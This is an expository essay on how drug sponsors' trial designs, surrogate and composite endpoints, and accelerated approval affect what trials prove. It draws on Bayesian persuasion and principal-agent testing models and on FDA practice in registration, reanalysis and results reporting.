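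The surrogate in many cancer trials is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies. It is easy to confuse with survival, but a drug can delay growth without helping anyone live longer. The FDA granted bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it lengthened progression-free survival. Later trials did not confirm a benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival gain to more deaths from the treatment. The manufacturer appealed, but the FDA removed the approval for breast cancer in late 2011.

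In a multiple myeloma trial, patients who took venetoclax went longer without their cancer growing than patients who didn't, but more of them died. The investigators found the higher number of deaths because they had included overall survival as a secondary endpoint.

Progression-free survival can still be a reasonable measure. *Overcoming the challenges of drug development in platinum-resistant ovarian cancer* describes it as preferable when patients often live for more than 18 months after their cancer grows and many in the control group then switch to the new drug. Switching makes the two groups' treatments more alike, which can hide a real benefit to overall survival. Delaying growth may also help patients in itself if it postpones symptoms or a harsher treatment, but a trial has to measure quality of life to show that. How well progression-free survival predicts overall survival varies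 with the type of cancer, its stage and the treatment, so researchers need to check it in each setting.

Progression-free survival also leaves more room for judgement than a date of death. Doctors have to read scans and decide whether a tumour has grown enough to count as progression, and in many cancer trials they know which drug the patient is taking. Haslam, Olivier and colleagues (2022), in *Duration of treatment in oncology clinical trials*, looked at cancer drugs that companies had first tested as the new treatment and that later served as the comparator for something newer. Median progression-free survival was 7.0 months when the drugs were the new treatment and 5.5 months when they were the comparator.

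Haslam and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the newer drug, but their evidence is weak. Patients stayed on the old drug for a shorter time in 11 of the 23 later trials and for longer in the other 12, as one would expect if there were no bias. The later trials may also have enrolled different patients. However, only one of the 23 was blinded, so bias was possible.

### The case for early access

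For a patient, the main argument for accelerated approval is that someone with a year to live can't wait three years for a confirmatory trial. That person would die waiting for a drug that works, and may lose little by trying one that doesn't.

Accelerated approval sometimes benefits patients greatly. Merck says that it brought pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave people on Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain, and nearly half produced none. A policy of taking chances can be expected to produce uneven results like these, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show that the policy is wrong.

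The argument is weaker when a drug has serious side effects or a decent alternative exists. It also assumes patients know what they are agreeing to. Manyara and colleagues looked for an example of a trial protocol that provided for telling participants that the trial used a surrogate, and couldn't find one. In 2020, nearly twice as many Medicare patients received an accelerated-approval cancer drug with no survival benefit as received one with a survival benefit.

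Early access can also make it harder to learn whether a drug works. Once the drug is on sale, fewer patients volunteer for a trial in which they might not get it, so future patients have to take the same risk with no better information.

### Aducanumab

Relying on a surrogate is harder to defend for aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, than for the usual cancer drug. The regulator normally relies on progression-free survival because the overall survival results aren't in yet. Biogen had already measured the outcomes that mattered to patients, the rates at which their memory and daily functioning declined.

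Biogen ran two large trials of the same design for its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data came in, one trial showed slightly slower decline at the high dose and the other showed no benefit. The FDA's outside advisers voted against approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three of the advisers then resigned.

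Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Medicare decided to cover such drugs only for patients in approved studies, because it wasn't convinced that clearing amyloid helped them. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before its confirmatory trial finished.

The evidence for amyloid as a surrogate has since improved. Lecanemab, a similar drug, also cleared amyloid, and it slowed decline by about half a point on an 18-point scale over 18 months. The FDA gave it full approval in 2023, though whether patients would notice half a point is disputed. The FDA didn't have the lecanemab result in 2021. It had two conflicting trials of aducanumab, and it switched to an endpoint that the drug was sure to meet.

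The FDA had been flexible about a surrogate before. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which boys lack the protein dystrophin. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that key FDA staff thought a dystrophin level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the drug produced less than 1%.

### The 2022 reform and what followed

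Companies were also slow to run their confirmatory trials. In 2022 a government inspector found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that the trials for 35 of them were past their original completion dates. That December, Congress changed the law so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can withdraw failed drugs more quickly. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

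In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA considers a confirmatory trial under way if it has started enrolling, has a realistic completion date and is making progress towards it. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval FDA revises guidance*, the agency also won't consider accelerated approval if a proper confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn. The first contested withdrawal under the new procedure took seven months, while the two before it took 11 and 30 months.

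But the FDA doesn't always act on a failed trial. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne, missed the primary endpoint in its confirmatory trial, but the agency gave it full approval for some patients. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA told the company to stop shipping it, then allowed it again for boys who can still walk. Many of their parents had campaigned for this. In November 2025 the same company reported that two of its other Duchenne drugs had done no better than placebo in confirmatory trials, but it still planned to seek full approval for them.

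About 200 drugs were on sale under accelerated approval in April 2026. The reform should get confirmatory trials started sooner, but it doesn't require companies to measure survival or quality of life in them, so a drug approved on one surrogate measure can still get full approval on another.

### Composite endpoints

Sponsors can also shorten a trial by using a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as soon as any one of several events happens, such as a stroke, a heart attack or death. This gives the trial more events to count, so it needs fewer patients. But every event counts the same, so the most common one, which is usually the least serious, affects the result most.

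Rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar, shows how much this can matter. The DREAM trial (2006) gave it or a placebo to 5,269 people at risk of diabetes. The primary endpoint was diabetes or death:

| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death (primary endpoint) | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| Diabetes | 10.6% | 25.0% |
| Death | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The drug cut the risk of "diabetes or death" by more than half, but almost all of the difference came from diabetes, which doctors diagnose by measuring blood sugar. The composite outcome was therefore mostly a surrogate, though it also included death. It didn't include heart failure, which 14 people developed on the drug and two on placebo.

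*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* uses rosiglitazone to illustrate a badly chosen outcome, because the drug lowered blood sugar but the European Union later withdrew it. The main concern was heart attacks, although the evidence on them was less clear than the evidence on heart failure, and the FDA eased its own restrictions in 2013.

Composite outcomes are less of a problem when the drug affects all their parts similarly. In PARADIGM-HF, for example, cardiovascular deaths and hospitalisations for heart failure each fell by about a fifth. Readers can check this when a paper reports the parts separately.

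### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

A sponsor may also leave a harm out of the endpoints. Merck designed the VIGOR trial to show that its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and its primary endpoint was serious stomach and bowel problems such as bleeding ulcers. There were 2.1 such events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib, compared with 4.5 on naproxen.

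The published paper, from 2000, also reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. Heart attacks were a safety finding rather than the outcome the trial was designed to test, and the paper suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib caused them. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

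The paper also undercounted heart attacks. It reported 17 on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, but left out three more patients on rofecoxib who had heart attacks before the trial ended, because the researchers had stopped counting heart problems a month before they stopped counting stomach problems. The journal's editors objected publicly in 2005, when they learned that some authors had known about the extra cases before publication. If heart attacks had been part of the primary endpoint, Merck would have had to count them for as long as it counted stomach problems.

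The answer came from another Merck trial, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on placebo. Merck took the drug off the market in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

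## What a test proves when the party being tested chose it

A sponsor's choice of comparator, dose, patients and endpoint affects how easily its drug passes a trial. Economists and statisticians have worked out how much a pass should convince an evaluator, depending on what she knows about the test and what it cost to run.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before any test, that an answer has a probability *p* of being right. Right answers pass the test at a rate *r*, and wrong answers pass at a rate *f*, the false-pass rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that an answer is right once it has passed:

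*probability after a pass = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)*

If 300 of 1,000 answers are right, a test that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will pass those 300 and 35 of the 700 wrong ones. A pass therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 30% to 300/335, or about 90%. If the test also passed every wrong answer, a pass would leave that probability at 30%.

By Bayes' rule, the strength of a pass as evidence that an answer is right depends on the ratio of the pass rate for right answers to the pass rate for wrong ones. If 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones pass a hard test, passing it is as convincing as passing an easy test that 100% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass, because the ratio is 10 to 1 in both cases.

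The false-pass rate also depends on what the evaluator means by "wrong". In suzetrigine's trials, the rate was low if "wrong" means that the drug does nothing, but probably very high if it means that the drug works only as well as ibuprofen, since such a drug would very likely beat a placebo.

### A test designed in the open

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how much a designer can gain by choosing the test when the evaluator knows exactly how it works. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds. The judge starts from a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50%.

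The same numbers apply to 100 answers, of which 30 are right. The evaluator accepts none of them without a test and 30 with a perfect test. She will accept every answer that passes as long as at least half of the passing answers are right, so the designer's best test passes all 30 right answers and 30 of the 70 wrong ones, a false-pass rate of 3/7, or 43%. The evaluator then accepts 60 answers, and half of those are wrong.

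If *t* is the probability at which the evaluator accepts, the highest false-pass rate the designer can get away with is:

*f = p × (1 − t) / ((1 − p) × t)*

At a bar of 90%, this comes to 0.03/0.63, or 1/21 (just under 5%). She then accepts a third of all answers, and one in ten of those is wrong.

In the first case the evaluator gains nothing from the test. Without it she rejects all 100 answers and is correct about 70. With it she correctly rejects 40 and correctly accepts 30, again 70 in total. She now accepts 30 right answers but also 30 wrong ones, and an evaluator with a 50% bar counts those as equally important. She knows the false-pass rate and correctly concludes that a passing answer has an even chance of being right, so nobody has deceived her. The designer has made the test just informative enough to change her decision, and she would have accepted fewer answers if it were any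 more informative.

She could do better by announcing a stricter bar than she needs. If she would accept an answer that is 50% likely to be right but commits to accepting only at 90%, the designer has to cut the false-pass rate to 1/21, and she judges nearly 97 answers in 100 correctly. This works only if she would really turn down an answer at 60% and the designer can build a test that good.

A designer may also prefer no test at all. If an evaluator accepts any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, and already gives this one a 60% chance, it will accept the answer untested, so a test can only make acceptance less likely.

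Kamenica and Gentzkow give drug trials as a real case that roughly fits their assumptions, because sponsors register the design before they have any data. They also prove that letting the designer withhold results would not change the outcome if the evaluator knew which test had been run and could verify whatever she was shown, because she would treat silence as a failure. No other way of communicating would leave the designer better off, if the evaluator reasons correctly and both start from the same beliefs. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) later extended the method to tests that cost more the more uncertainty they remove.

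### When the evaluator can't see the design

Kamenica (2019) describes decision makers in this theory as understanding how their information was generated, but many evaluators don't. Suppose our evaluator sees only that an answer passed. If she assumes a false-pass rate of 5%, she will believe the answer is 90% likely to be right. If the designer used the test that passes 3/7 of wrong answers, the true probability is 50%.

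The designer also no longer has to limit the share of wrong answers that pass to 3/7. The evaluator's belief depends on the rate she assumes, so the designer could use a test that every wrong answer passes. She would still believe that a passing answer was 90% likely to be right, but only 30% of the answers she accepted would be. A more suspicious evaluator would expect this and ignore the pass, even if the test were strict. A designer with a strict test therefore has a reason to show her how it works.

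A designer can get a similar result with perfectly good tests by running several and reporting one that the answer passed. If each test has a false-pass rate of 5% and the tests are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes at least one of *k* tests is:

*1 − 0.95^k*

For ten tests this is 40%. The next table assumes that right answers always pass and that the evaluator thinks there was only one test:

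| Tests run | Chance that a wrong answer passes at least one | What the evaluator believes after a pass | True probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | 90% | 65% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 90% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 90% | 32% |

Ten tries with a strict test are about as misleading as one try with the 3/7 test. Publication bias misleads readers of medical journals in the same way when companies leave failed trials unpublished. The chance that a wrong answer passes at least one test rises more slowly with each try if the tests share the same flaws, because a wrong answer then tends to pass all of them or none.

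An evaluator who knows about all ten tests can correct for them by requiring a false-pass rate of 0.5% on each, which brings the overall rate back to about 5%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that whether it is needed depends on how much the extra tests cost. No correction is needed if ten tests cost ten times as much as one, but the full correction is needed if the extra tests are free.

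### Cost as a screen

The reasoning behind this comes from Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. He considers a company that knows its drug is useless and asks whether it would pay for a trial anyway. If the trial costs *c* and approval is worth *b*, the trial is worth running whenever:

*f × b > c*

Suppose a late-stage trial costs $35 million, Oostrom's average, and approval brings in $1 billion. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a trial of the useless drug brings in $50 million on average, for a profit of $15 million. The company breaks even at a false-pass rate of 3.5% (35/1,000), and below that it does better not to run the trial. Repeating the trial doesn't change the break-even point. At 5%, the company would need 20 attempts on average, costing $700 million, to earn the $1 billion.

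Tetenov therefore recommends that regulators keep the false-pass rate below *c/b*. He reasons that bad proposals take almost no effort to produce, so a rule that makes them profitable could attract any number of them.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it won't, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would make $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, even though the test hasn't changed.

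Actual approval rules are usually stricter than 5%. Bates and colleagues calculated what a company could expect to make by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of FDA policy, with total trial costs of $50 million:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
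| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved aducanumab after one of two trials succeeded.

A company's willingness to pay for a trial is also evidence about its drug. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, start from a company that runs a trial only if it expects at least to break even. It must think that the chance of approval is at least *c/b*. The chance that its drug is useless and passes anyway is at most *f*. Dividing the second by the first gives a limit on false approvals:

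*share of approved drugs that don't work ≤ f × b / c*

With a $35 million cost, a $1 billion reward and the two-trial rule, the limit is about 2%. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the formula gives 143%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The regulator doesn't need an opinion about the drug, and the companies don't have to judge their drugs correctly, as long as they aren't losing money on trials overall. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the argument to companies that dislike risk, as most do, and so need better odds before they will pay for a trial.

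The right threshold depends on the drug's value. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the break-even rate at about 15% for an average phase III trial, which implies a reward of only about seven times the cost. The $1 billion example assumes a much more lucrative drug. Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial rule is stricter than necessary for typical drugs and too lax for best-selling drugs.

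A company can also choose how large a trial to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows that a company whose drug is worse than existing ones does best with the smallest trial the regulator allows, because a small trial costs less and its result depends more on luck. Requiring a minimum size therefore helps keep such drugs off the market. Strict rules can also keep out some useful drugs, such as treatments for rare diseases, because they may not earn enough to pay for a trial.

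A company that can stop a trial as soon as the results look good gets many chances to pass for the cost of one trial. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) works out rules that keep this from making a useless drug profitable. The rules use a running score of the evidence that starts at 1 and, for a useless drug, doesn't rise on average. The chance that such a drug's score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. If the regulator grants a $1 billion reward only when the score reaches 29, a useless drug earns at most about $34.5 million on average, slightly less than the $35 million the trial costs. The proposal requires regulators to control how much a company can earn, which the FDA doesn't do.

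All of these protections weaken as tests become cheaper. If a test costs $1 and acceptance is worth $1,000, the break-even false-pass rate is 0.1%. If the test costs one cent, as a short simulation might, the break-even rate falls to 0.001%, and a designer whose test has an actual false-pass rate of 5% can expect to get a wrong answer through for about 20 cents. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own model, where an approval threshold discourages manipulation only while data are costly to collect. When tests cost almost nothing, the evaluator learns almost nothing from the designer's decision to run one, and has to rely on her prior and the test's real false-pass rate across all the designer's tries.

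### When picking the best result helps

Reporting only the best results can help an evaluator who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random result with the highest of several. The highest is bound to look better, but an evaluator who knows how many results the researcher chose from can allow for that by raising her pass mark. Whether the selection helps her then depends on whether the highest result is a more reliable guide than a random one.

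Whether selecting the best result helps or hurts the evaluator depends on how luck is distributed. If luck follows a normal distribution, very high values are rare, and the best of ten results varies about 40% less than a single result, so a good drug's best result is easier to tell from a bad drug's. If luck follows an exponential distribution, very high values are more common, and the best of ten varies about 25% more than a single result, so the evaluator would be better off with one result picked at random. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, selection makes no difference to her.

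Some examiners let candidates choose what they are tested on. Candidates for the *agrégation*, a French competition for teaching posts, draw two subjects and choose the one they can do better. Whether this choice improves the exam depends on how performance varies between subjects.

Other kinds of selection are worse for the evaluator. If she sees only results above a fixed cut-off, she learns less even when the noise is normally distributed, and a journal that prints only significant results is closer to this case. Researchers can also interfere with randomisation by steering the healthiest patients towards the new drug. In slides on the same work, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) cite Schulz and colleagues, who found that measured treatment effects were up to 41% larger in trials that poorly concealed which treatment the next patient would get.

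In an earlier version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues (2018) find that even an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can gain from it if she starts out strongly inclined to reject. Flattering results make her accept more often, and she may gain more from the good drugs she would have turned down than she loses on the bad ones. But uncertainty about how many results the researcher had to choose from tends to hurt the evaluator. The evaluator in the table of repeated tests didn't know that number and saw only a pass, so she couldn't make the correction that selection's benefits usually depend on.

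### Approval rules and the decision to keep testing

Companies usually gather evidence in stages and decide as they go whether to continue. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani modelled this in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). In an earlier version, as Di Tillio and colleagues describe it, the company pays for evidence over time and reports it truthfully when it applies for approval. Tetenov adds that the company and the regulator start from the same beliefs, and that the regulator influences the research only through its approval decision.

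A simplified calculation shows the trade-off such a regulator faces. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but the expected change is zero. Suppose the company and the regulator both start out believing a drug has a 30% chance of working, and the company applies for approval when that probability reaches 50% and gives up when it falls to 10%. Half of all drugs must then reach 50%, because the average of 50% and 10% is 30%. If research were free, the company would give up only when certain of failure, and 60% of drugs would reach 50%, the same share as in the prosecutor's case.

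If the regulator raises its bar to 90% and the company still gives up at 10%, a quarter of drugs win approval, and nine in ten of those work. The company abandons the other three-quarters, and one in ten of those would have worked. So a quarter of the useful drugs are lost, compared with a sixth under the lower bar. The real loss would probably be larger, because a company facing a higher bar has less reason to keep paying for research.

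### Assumptions that fail in practice

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the designer can set the false-pass rate exactly, which no drug company can do. The two parties in the model also start with the same prior beliefs, whereas a company with phase II data often knows more than anyone else. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuasion between people who start with different beliefs, and mentions a drug company choosing its first animal tests as an example.

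The evaluator may not understand the design even when it is public. Researchers who repeated the conclusions of Pfizer's voriconazole trial without criticising its design were more like the evaluator who assumes the rate is 5% than the judge who knows it is 3/7.

The cost models leave out the sponsor's most useful choices. Bates and colleagues state that their model excludes hidden actions by the company that affect the trial's outcome. Their 0.0625% is the chance that a drug no better than its comparator passes both trials by luck. If the comparator is a rival drug at too low a dose, a new drug no better than a proper dose of the rival could pass both trials easily, and the threshold would do little to deter its maker.

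Other omissions make the models too pessimistic. In the models, a useless drug earns as much as a good one once approved, but in practice insurers may refuse to pay for it and patients may sue. These risks lower the reward for a false pass and raise the break-even rate.

Finally, the regulator in Tetenov's model deters companies from testing useless drugs by committing to a rule in advance. The FDA keeps considerable discretion, as its approval of aducanumab showed. A company that expects the FDA to be flexible has more reason to pay for a trial of a doubtful drug.

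## What regulators require of trials that sponsors design

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must give the FDA "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress introduced this rule in 1962. Before that, companies had to show only that their drugs were safe. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the company usually designs and pays for them. Regulators try to influence the design before the trial starts, and afterwards they check how the company ran the trial and whether its numbers are correct.

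### Advice and agreements before the trial

A company normally proposes a design and the FDA comments on it. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance, asks companies to discuss their plans with the agency by the end of phase II. The FDA's comments can shape a trial. Packer, for example, cited the agency's strong support when he defended the double run-in in PARADIGM-HF.

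A company can also ask the FDA for a written agreement on its protocol, called a special protocol assessment. If FDA staff accept the proposed size, endpoints and analysis, the agency can't object to them later unless an important scientific problem emerges after the trial begins.

Amarin wanted to sell its fish-oil drug Vascepa to more patients, and the FDA agreed to the design of a trial that measured triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The drug lowered them, but the FDA withdrew its agreement in 2013 because other drugs that lowered triglycerides had failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials. The European Medicines Agency also advises companies on their trial designs, but its advice binds neither the agency nor the company.

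A sponsor's discussions with the agency mostly constrain the endpoint, the size of the trial and the analysis. They constrain the choice of comparator less, because the agency is deciding whether the design could support approval. For example, a company that proposes to test a painkiller against a placebo doesn't have to explain why it isn't testing it against ibuprofen.

### Guidance on control groups and statistics

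Much of what regulators tell companies is already in guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The FDA issued the council's guideline on statistics, E9, in 1998 and its guideline on control groups, E10, in 2001.

The statistical rules limit sponsors more. A sponsor should fix its main analysis in advance, and if it tests several doses or endpoints, it has to allow for the extra chances of success. Under a 2021 addendum to E9, sponsors should also define exactly which effect they are estimating. In the suzetrigine trials, Vertex had to choose whether to estimate pain relief from the drug alone or the relief patients experienced with ibuprofen as a rescue. A sponsor must state that choice, but the addendum usually allows either option.

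The FDA accepts control groups that receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the same drug, or another drug. In some circumstances it also accepts a control group of patients from outside the trial. When patients on a drug do better than a randomised control group of any kind, including one given a placebo, the FDA regards this as generally strong evidence that the drug works.

Regulators have a good scientific reason for accepting placebos. If a new drug and an old one do equally well in a non-inferiority trial, either both worked or neither did, and the trial alone can't show which. For example, the FDA had approved all 12 of the older antidepressants that Turner and colleagues studied, but it judged only about half of the drugs' 74 trials positive. When two antidepressants tie, the trial may have been one in which no antidepressant would have beaten a placebo. The FDA therefore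 wants the older drug in a non-inferiority trial to have already shown a large and consistent effect in similar patients.

A trial with both a placebo group and a rival drug, like Vertex's, avoids this problem but needs more patients. E10 also discusses how to make a comparison with a rival fair, and warns about poorly chosen doses and about enrolling patients the rival has already failed to help. This guidance helps only if the sponsor chooses to include a rival.

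In its draft, the FDA also says that entry rules should reflect the people who will take the drug, and that sponsors should exclude people only for scientific reasons. However, the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, not a requirement.

### Registration

Registration requires a sponsor to declare its primary endpoint publicly, so readers can notice if the published paper features a different one. It doesn't restrict the sponsor's choice of comparator, dose or patients.

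Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration in trials funded by the NHLBI, the American agency that paid for CAST. They found 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart and circulation problems, and split them by publication date:

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
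| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 (CAST) | 1 |

Their suggested explanation is that investigators used to measure many outcomes and present the best one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, those 12 trials might have looked positive too.

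Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and they considered other explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running its trials. Tougher comparators don't explain the drop, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Neither does a loss of industry support, because companies gave money or drugs to 23 of the later trials.

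The later trials were also less likely to use a marker such as blood pressure or an artery scan as the primary outcome. Going by the outcomes listed in the paper, roughly 16 of the 30 early trials did, compared with four of the later ones. But this explains little of the drop in positive results. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, about seven of 14 early trials showed a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

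The timing of registration is a bigger weakness in the argument. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, when the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened to the public. Their investigators registered them after starting but before publishing, so registration may have discouraged them from switching endpoints at the end but can't have influenced their original plans. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to dismiss as chance, but registration may have caused only part of it.

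Broader studies have found smaller differences. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) compared 322 trials from Cochrane reviews in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*. Trials registered late or not at all reported odds ratios about 19% more favourable than those registered in advance, but the confidence interval ran from 35% more favourable to 2% less. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (2017) found "little evidence of a difference" between registered and unregistered trials in how often they reported positive findings.

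One reason may be that researchers often register trials too late for registration to matter. The Dechartres data include 225 registered trials. Researchers registered only 74 of them by about the time enrolment began, and 54 after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, when they may have known which outcome looked best. Companies registered 34% of their trials in advance, compared with 23% for non-profit funders.

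Industry-funded trials can succeed more often than others even when every trial is registered. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* reports on 83 registered heart trials with results. Of the 55 funded by industry, 30 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 28. Oostrom found almost no sponsorship effect in registered trials, but she compared trials of the same drugs. The companies in the heart trials may have had better drugs or chosen easier comparisons, and registration doesn't prevent either.

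### Inspections and reanalysis

Once a company applies for approval, regulators can inspect the hospitals that ran the trial. Inspectors compare the submitted data with patients' records and check that staff followed the protocol. They can't visit many sites. In 2007, the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites in the preceding years.

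Serious faults in how a company ran a trial can make the result unusable. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, where the drug's effects are so noticeable that patients can tell they are taking it and may try harder. But inspection does little about a bad design. For example, an inspector can confirm that every control patient received the dose in the protocol, even if that dose was too low for a fair test.

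The FDA also receives data on individual patients, and its statisticians rerun the company's main analyses. The European agency has traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses, but it began a pilot project with raw data in 2022. In 2026, the FDA announced plans to follow some trials as they happen. RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* quotes Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, saying that its staff would see safety signals and endpoints agreed in advance "in real time".

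Reanalysis limits a sponsor's freedom to choose a flattering statistical method after seeing the data. The antidepressant trials suggest that the FDA's review does this fairly well, because its reviewers had the original plans and all the results, and recognised many failures that journals left out or presented as successes. FDA staff also challenged the flattering abstract of one voriconazole trial.

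Still, reviewers can analyse only the data the sponsor chose to collect, so no reanalysis could make up for the lack of an ibuprofen group in suzetrigine's trials.

### Posting the results

American law requires sponsors of most drug trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing, which makes failed trials harder to hide. Posted results also tend to describe side effects more completely than journal articles do, according to research cited in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026). But the law doesn't stop a sponsor from writing a flattering journal article about the same data.

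Many sponsors don't report results as the law requires. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the FDA sent reminders on March 30, 2026, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. Of the trials that the agency thought "highly likely" to be covered by the law, 29.6% had no results. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA didn't disclose which years it had examined, so we can't tell from this figure whether compliance is improving.

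Estimates of delays vary. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the median time to post results fell from 29 months in 2007 to 12 in 2015 and 10 in 2020. The 2020 figure is probably too low because results posted after a long delay weren't yet available to count. Narayan and colleagues found much longer average delays for trials linked to newly approved drugs, 841 days for randomised trials of drugs approved in 2016 and 1,226 days for those approved in 2020. A few very late trials can raise an average a lot but barely change a median.

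According to Narayan and colleagues, the FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day. By 2021, it had issued only four formal notices of noncompliance and collected no fines, although the potential fines came to an estimated $19 billion. The agency usually starts with a preliminary warning. At about the time of the 2026 reminders, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 such warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

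The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to be stricter. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. This leniency makes practical sense if most sponsors post their results after a warning, but it also lets a company with an embarrassing result wait for the warning at little financial risk.

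### Why the FDA used to ask for two trials

The 1962 law referred to "investigations" in the plural, which the FDA usually took to mean at least two successful trials. One reason to require two is that a single success may be luck. At the usual threshold, a useless drug appears better than its comparator by chance in 250 of 10,000 trials, but it does so in two trials in a row only about six times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). A second trial can also reveal a mistake or local peculiarity that affected the first, especially if different people run it in different hospitals.

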